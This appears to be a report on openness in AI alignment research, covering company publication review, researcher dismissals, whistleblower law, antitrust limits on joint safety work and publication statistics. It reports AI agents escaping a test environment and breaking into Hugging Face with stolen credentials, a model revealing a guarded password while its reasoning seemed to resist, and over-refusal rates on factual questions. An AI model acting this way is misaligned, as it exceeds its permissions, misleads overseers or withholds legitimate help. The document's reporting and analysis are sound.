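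Outsiders can't count how many papers companies refuse to publish. If a company publishes 50 alignment papers in a year, nobody outside can tell whether reviewers stopped two more or 50 more. The falling share of papers from industry doesn't show how many were refused, because some may never have been written. Press accounts of review don't come from a random sample of researchers either. People whose papers were approved easily have no reason to call a journalist, which makes review look harsher than it is, but current employees with complaints have good reason to stay quiet, which has the opposite effect.

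AI companies are also open at times, including about embarrassing events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Companies also allow some joint papers on shared problems. Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni started a position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring with people from across the industry before all three joined OpenAI.

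### Talking to people outside

Much collaboration happens in calls, messages and shared notes, before there is a draft to review. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang managed safety programmes.

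Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies on outside contact during the investigation. They also wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that close contact with outsiders was necessary to build trust. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, work that can also raise questions under antitrust law. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

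Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, not outside collaboration. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The letter says that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about Astra's design to The Information, a technology news site.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, with nothing in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public reply to the letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires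 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right, because the three have an interest in presenting their conduct well and OpenAI has given no details that anyone could check. An employer may have sound legal and privacy reasons for withholding such details, but the remaining staff then don't know what their colleagues did wrong. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, a cautious researcher may respond by telling outside partners less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

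OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the leak was a document of ideas on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said this kind of sharing was normal at OpenAI. The company said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. If his account is right, he lost his job for sharing ideas in a way that is common among academics.

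### Leaving the company

Researchers who leave an AI company may be bound by a non-compete agreement, which forbids them to join a rival for a set time. California courts won't enforce most of these agreements, but British courts will enforce reasonable ones, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year and kept paying them during that time. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

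A year of being paid not to work is a long time in AI research. How much the restriction on joining competitors affects a move to a university depends on the contract, since a university isn't an obvious competitor. A notice period delays any move, because the employee has to serve it before the job ends. By the time the researcher can discuss ideas freely with a new group, some of those ideas may be out of date.

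A larger dispute began in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI had used these terms since at least 2019, and they became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details. A researcher bound by such a clause who moved to a university could still risk a large part of their savings by publishing a critical study of OpenAI's models.

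Altman responded within days that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. The company then wrote to former employees to release them from their promises not to disparage it, unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It said in July 2024 that it had dropped them from its standard agreement and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

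In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks of their employers' work. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter the day it appeared and pointed out that the group offered few details of the recklessness it alleged. The agreements may partly explain the lack of detail, which makes it hard for readers to judge how serious the concerns were.

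Equity gives people a reason to stay quiet even when no contract requires it. Employees usually can't sell shares in a private company until it arranges a sale or goes public, so they may still hold them years after leaving and lose money if their criticism lowers the price. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before his first shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised in the same statement.

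### What people say when they go

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was not an alignment researcher. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would in future.

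David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a few weeks later. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI left too little time for care between launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems do. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. No report linked Robinson's departure to the three dismissals that week.

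Both men harshly criticized their former employers. Their most widely reported statements were opinions about risk and culture, which they could give without revealing how a model worked. Robinson cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already disclosed. Such criticism can warn the public and put pressure on managers, but it gives an alignment group at a university little to test or build on.

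Employees who stay can also speak out. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Several of Coxon's former colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the companies' rules on posting to X as largely freewheeling. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", including 394 from OpenAI by the count in Korbak and colleagues' letter.

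Curi attributes much of this freedom to the scarcity of the best researchers, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A new PhD graduate has much less bargaining power. An employee may find it easier to denounce the company's strategy in public than to send a university colleague the results of a failed experiment. Companies seem to guard technical information, which collaborators need, more closely than opinions.

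### When the law protects a warning

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The June 2024 letter argued that the ordinary laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal acts and many risks from AI were not yet regulated. California responded to that gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

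| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
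| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A suspected breach of the law | Public authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Workers in general | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and attempts to hide them | The employer, a lawyer or a designated regulator; the press only under stricter conditions |

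SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against these employees or using contracts to stop them from making protected reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right about it.

The act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An alignment researcher's finding that a model hides its intentions during safety tests might meet this standard, but a finding that it flatters users or performs worse than a rival's model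 almost certainly would not.

The list of recipients leaves out journalists, university researchers and independent evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 would not have covered Coxon's posts or Robinson's essay. The law protects only people whose work involves serious safety incidents. An alignment researcher who tests models before release probably qualifies, but someone who works on theory or pretraining may not.

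When a company's reviewers refuse a paper, the researcher often has no breach of the law or imminent catastrophe to report. If there is a real danger, the researcher can report it to the attorney general, but SB 53 gives no right to publish the paper or to have a university colleague check the result. The researcher can try again to persuade the reviewers, or resign and repeat the work elsewhere from public information, leaving the drafts, code and data with the company.

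## Competition law and joint work between rival companies

Antitrust law, known outside the United States as competition law, restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions are a weak defence. Two alignment researchers at different universities can agree to share every failed experiment and to hold back a paper until both are ready. If they worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, a lawyer would want to see the agreement first, even if both employers supported it.

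### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only where there is an agreement, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break it, even if its rivals then do the same.

Courts apply one of two tests to agreements between rival companies, as the lawyer Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without hearing the companies' reasons. These are usually agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

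When courts judge an agreement between rivals, they count only its benefits to competition, and safety may not be one of them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that the risks from AI are far larger and fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but no one knows whether a court would accept that.

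The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue. A promise from federal officials not to sue therefore does not prevent suits by states or customers. Private plaintiffs who win normally receive treble damages, or three times their loss.

### Protection for research ventures

Congress softened these rules for joint research in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, which it first passed in 1984 and extended in 1993. Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts to carry out joint research ventures. The act defines these ventures broadly, including theoretical analysis, experiments, testing models and exchanging research information.

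Companies can get further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a short notice. If someone later sues over work described in the notification and wins, the companies pay only the actual loss, with interest and legal costs. For a loss of $10 million, that would reduce the damages from $30 million to $10 million.

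The act doesn't protect agreements to divide a market or to limit what members produce outside the venture. Members can exchange information about prices, costs or sales only if the venture reasonably requires it. They also can't bar one another from other research, except as needed to protect confidential information and results. OpenAI and Google could register a project to develop tests for deception, but the act wouldn't cover a promise not to release new models until the tests were ready. Informal cooperation is also less secure, because the act guarantees review under the rule of reason for making or performing a contract.

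European Union law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it automatically exempts many joint research projects. Competitors generally qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent and they meet conditions such as those on access to the results. Companies with a larger combined share can still work together, but they have to assess for themselves whether the benefits justify the restrictions. The exemption doesn't cover agreements to limit output or to stop participants from doing unrelated research.

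American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines set out safety zones for arrangements that the agencies would normally not challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped frontier AI companies, because so few such companies exist. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to address AI safety specifically.

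### Which joint activities are risky

Most alignment research is far less serious than the conduct that courts condemn outright. The table ranks five activities, using Felstead's analysis for all but the first.

| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Very low | The company can decide alone, and everyone can use the result |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | The tests can improve products and reveal little about future plans |
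| Sharing data on safety incidents | Low if limited to safety | The reports may also reveal launch dates or customer information |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Each company learns what its rival is about to sell |
| Agreeing to slow development | High | A court may treat the agreement as a limit on output |

Companies take on more legal risk if they decide together what to withhold from publication. A company can embargo its own paper, but an agreement between two rivals to keep a useful method off the market could restrict competition. Telling a rival how an AI agent escaped from a test environment is also safer than telling it when the company expects to sell a repaired version.

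A joint slowdown is legally risky even when the companies plan it carefully. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and other developers stop work on similar models once they are told. The developers investigate the problem and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds. They also don't publish related research during the pause, so the scheme would restrict open collaboration as well as product development.

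Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. A contract that commits them all to pausing is much riskier, because it resembles an ordinary agreement to limit output. But a company has little reason to pause without assurance that its rivals will too. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

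A promise in OpenAI's charter could run into the same problem. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to agree to be helped. The charter leaves the terms to later agreements, so nobody can say yet whether they would be lawful.

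### What companies have done together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results simultaneously in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

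In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers put a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the easier version. On a harder version, Opus 4 once identified the trick in its written reasoning and then revealed the password anyway. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had resisted the attack.

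The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people while pursuing a goal of its own, and found the lowest rates in o3 and Sonnet 4.

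Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic rated o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI warned that each company knew its own models better and didn't have the same access to the other's. Some test conversations came from people looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so replaying them could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Errors in automatic grading also made Claude look worse on one jailbreak test until researchers accounted for them. But the exercise did put each company's models through unfamiliar tests and produced public criticism that neither company's own reviewers fully controlled.

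The companies tested only released models. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface, so a university group with enough money could have run many of the same tests, though not with the safeguards relaxed.

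The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, provides a more regular channel between companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to exchange information, but Felstead found very few public details about how the exchanges work, so outsiders can't tell how much alignment research passes between members. The Forum also runs a fund for independent safety research, so some of its work can reach academics directly.

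On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines compete for passengers but share safety information. Lehane's comparison supports exchanging reports of accidents and near misses, but it is little help in deciding whether competitors may agree to release new products more slowly.

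### The dispute over a waiver

Lehane spoke three days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation through a standards body or waivers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

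Sam Altman welcomed the essay but said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman's position is reasonable for joint tests and incident reports, which probably don't need an exemption, but limits on the rate of progress are much harder to defend under existing law.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and an order to stop the conduct. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

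The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' statements, and have no leaked emails or minutes of meetings. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' responses were the acceptance, and Lehane confirmed that the companies were working together. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky.

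Several executives can support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour isn't enough to show a conspiracy. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does because it concerns actual talks, but he said they were about safety and did not mention limiting the speed of development. Even if the plaintiffs lose, company lawyers may become more reluctant to let researchers publicly discuss joint work or ask what the law allows.

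### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on this problem in July 2026. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader. It covers AI that helps someone build biological or cyber weapons, AI that greatly reduces people's ability to monitor or shut it down, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers.

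The bill would let organisations share information and help each other with these risks without breaking antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The notice would stay secret, so customers and outside researchers might not learn why a model was late.

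Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of their conduct, if any, had another purpose. They couldn't use the information-sharing provision to fix prices or divide markets. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop cooperation that would break antitrust law without the exemption if that cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

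Much alignment research would qualify under the bill, but some would not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for scheming address the danger of losing control of AI, which the bill covers. Their tests for false answers or flattery might not qualify, unless the companies could connect those failings to one of the dangers the bill lists. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to research that doesn't qualify, and it probably already allows this kind of testing.

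The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. According to Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter said in September that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Claims Journal also described any AI legislation as unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

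### Whether an exemption is necessary

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared they wanted to keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name", because the largest companies would set safety standards for everyone else.

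Anthropic would also have something to gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked companies to coordinate. An agreement to slow down could protect that lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage would make it easier for companies to take part, but customers could lose the benefits of competition. Amodei's concern about safety may still be sincere.

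Other critics think the companies can already do what they need to. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks, and Congress added an explicit exemption for this in 2015. Some AI safety information may fall under those rules.

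Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them how it is likely to respond to a specific plan. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Several favoured using business review letters. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, and at least one was open to an exemption.

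Supporters of an exemption reply that the law can deter useful work even when the companies would win in court. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that the main harm comes from companies narrowing, delaying or abandoning projects because they are unsure of the law. A business review letter can't fully remove this uncertainty, since private plaintiffs and state attorneys general may still sue. *Buist v. Anthropic* suggests that the worry is realistic, though it doesn't show that fear of a lawsuit stopped any research project. Projects that never began leave little evidence, and a company that didn't want to cooperate could use antitrust law as an excuse.

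The argument for an exemption is therefore weak for routine alignment research and stronger for a binding slowdown. The engineers' case makes it risky to defend a slowdown agreement on safety grounds, and new guidance would not bind the courts. A law that required every frontier company to slow down would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. In November, Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself.

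Legal permission wouldn't make rivals trust each other. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that companies need trust, communication and shared standards. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that Zarkesh thought Anthropic had alienated the companies it hoped to influence by example. Zarkesh also praised Anthropic's safety research and the altruism of its staff. This is one former employee's view, and hostility didn't prevent the joint tests of 2025. But researchers are unlikely to tell a rival about their most revealing failures if they expect its executives to use them in an argument about which company is safer.

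### When universities face the same problem

University alignment groups rarely have to consider competition law when they work together. They don't usually sell competing AI models, so sharing plans or dividing up experiments has little effect on prices or on what customers can buy. They also publish most of their results, which gives every company the same chance to use them.

Universities aren't exempt from antitrust law. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on how many college football games could appear on television. The Court applied the rule of reason because sports leagues need some common rules, but it still found the limit unlawful because the colleges were selling broadcasts and their agreement restricted the supply.

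An alignment group could face a similar risk if it worked for several AI companies at once. For example, three companies might let the group test their unreleased models. If the group told one company that a rival's model had failed and would be late, it would be passing on commercially sensitive information. Companies that used the group to coordinate their launches could break the law without meeting, and the group might share the liability.

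The risk would increase if each company promised the group that it would pause whenever any of the three models failed a test. Alaga and Schuett suggest an arrangement of this kind, with a common auditor. Felstead thinks independent, objective tests would make the arrangement easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies, but one company's failure would still reduce what the others could sell.

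The group can avoid most of this risk by keeping each company's results and launch dates separate and letting each company decide for itself how to respond. It can then publish its general findings to everyone at the same time. If the companies want a joint research project, they and the university can register it under the 1993 act.

The Banks and Schiff bill would also cover universities, but anyone who received information under it would need internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. Before accepting the data, an academic group would have to decide whether its students could use them in a thesis or share them with colleagues elsewhere.

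## What publication records show

Publication records are one way to test whether universities are more open than companies. Several teams have counted AI papers by the authors' employers. They found that companies publish a good deal of safety research, often with academics, but that companies' share of papers at the main AI conferences has shrunk since about 2020. These figures are easy to misread because they depend heavily on how each team counts papers written jointly by company and university researchers.

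### How to count a joint paper

Suppose three researchers at Berkeley and one at Google DeepMind write a paper, with a Berkeley student as first author. Whole counting gives each participating institution full credit, so Berkeley and Google DeepMind get one paper each. Fractional counting splits a single credit equally among the authors, so Berkeley gets 0.75 and Google DeepMind gets 0.25. Some teams instead count any paper with a company author as an industry paper, or credit only the institution that led the work.

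| Counting rule | University's credit | Company's credit | Company's share of 100 such papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Fractional counting | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25 percent |
| Any company author makes it an industry paper | 0 | 1 | 100 percent |
| Only the leading institution gets credit | 1 | 0 | 0 percent |

Whole counting is a good measure of how often a company takes part in published research. Fractional counting is a better measure of how much of the work the company's staff did, but it gives a student who ran every experiment the same credit as a co-author who only commented on the draft.

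*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Google DeepMind led 42 of these safety papers but had at least one author on 107, so people elsewhere led about 60 percent of the safety papers its researchers worked on. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers evidently do a lot of their conference work on other people's projects. The analysis's main weakness is that it covered only organisations on a hand-picked list and, by its own estimate, missed about a tenth of their affiliations. It also credited academic and nonprofit groups with leading a paper more readily than it credited companies.

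### Safety papers from six universities and five companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

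The universities had 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383. Weighted by authorship, the counts were 438 and 255. This weighting raises the companies' share from 33 to 37 percent, presumably because the university papers had more co-authors at institutions outside the sample. Each author counted for one institution, and institutions on the list took priority, so a professor at Toronto who also worked for Google would count as Google.

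Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. Safety papers made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. The companies do publish some of their safety research, but publication counts can't show how much they withhold.

The companies do much better on citations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. For generative AI as a whole, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier count by the Emerging Technology Observatory, had a similar result. American universities were among the largest producers of safety articles, but Google ranked first for highly cited ones.

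A few famous papers account for much of this. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data left out about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. A company can also gain citations because its model is widely used, even if it shared nothing that outsiders could build on.

The comparison's biggest weakness is its choice of institutions. Six American universities are a small part of academia, so 438 to 255 isn't the ratio of academic to industry research. Strauss and colleagues also counted research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but not those from university groups, which favours the two companies. Their definition of safety and reliability includes privacy, security and bias, so many of the papers are not about alignment.

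### Topics that companies neglect

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risks and settings where people use AI. They found matches in only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The counts below are weighted by authorship, and the last column divides the universities' count by the companies'.

| Topic | Universities | Companies | Ratio |
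|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

A ratio well above 2.3 means companies neglect a topic more than universities do. This is true of misinformation and medicine, but companies give hallucinations and coding errors about twice as much of their attention as universities do. Companies have an obvious reason to study those errors, because they annoy paying customers. The row closest to alignment, which includes reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task), is near the overall ratio. Neither companies nor universities published much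 on it under those keywords.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a focus on catastrophic future risks, which companies share with some academic centres. They also found that companies had largely left research on ethics and bias to academics. But keyword searches are a crude way to find topics. A paper on patients would not count as medical unless it used one of a few terms such as "hospital" or "clinician", and when a topic has only eight or nine company papers, missing a handful would change the ratio a lot.

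### Fewer industry papers, better documented

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five large AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to check the text of each paper for authors who worked at a company. They counted a paper with any such author as an industry paper, even if all the other authors were academics. The industry share of papers reporting experiments peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell markedly.

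Industry's share of papers can shrink without companies publishing fewer of them. The five conferences published 5,921 papers in 2020 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by more than half. Companies may have published as much as before while academics published far more.

Coakley and colleagues also checked which of seven kinds of information that help others repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware details, each paper gave. They compared academic and industry papers on each item, at each conference and in each year. Industry papers did better in 200 of these comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. A difference that small could be due to chance. But academic papers were ahead until 2017, and industry papers have been ahead in most comparisons since 2018.

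The industry lead comes mostly from details such as the hardware and how authors divided their data. Academic papers were still more likely to share code at most of the conferences in 2024, and code is more useful to a collaborator than a list of hardware. In an earlier replication study that Coakley and colleagues drew on, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone.

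Both groups have become much more open by this measure. The share of papers with open code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage to conferences, and that the people who write it have academic habits. If they are right, the finding of good documentation applies only to work that companies chose to release. The method also has a weakness, because the language model checked whether a paper linked to code, not whether the code was complete or worked.

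### How often universities and companies write together

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took authors' affiliations directly from 20,549 papers published at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They matched institutions to a public registry, used automatic classifiers for names that didn't match, and settled the disputed ones by hand. Of these papers, 1,919 had authors from both universities and companies. The share of joint papers rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and then declined.

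Those joint papers were only about 9 percent of the total, but collaboration was normal for companies. Nearly nine in ten papers with a company author also had an academic one. Another 18,353 papers had no company author, which leaves fewer than 300 that companies wrote alone. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises earlier studies, including a larger sample from Färber and Tampakis (2024) that shows a similar but less lopsided pattern. That sample had about 3,800 joint papers, 1,500 from companies alone and 72,000 from academics.

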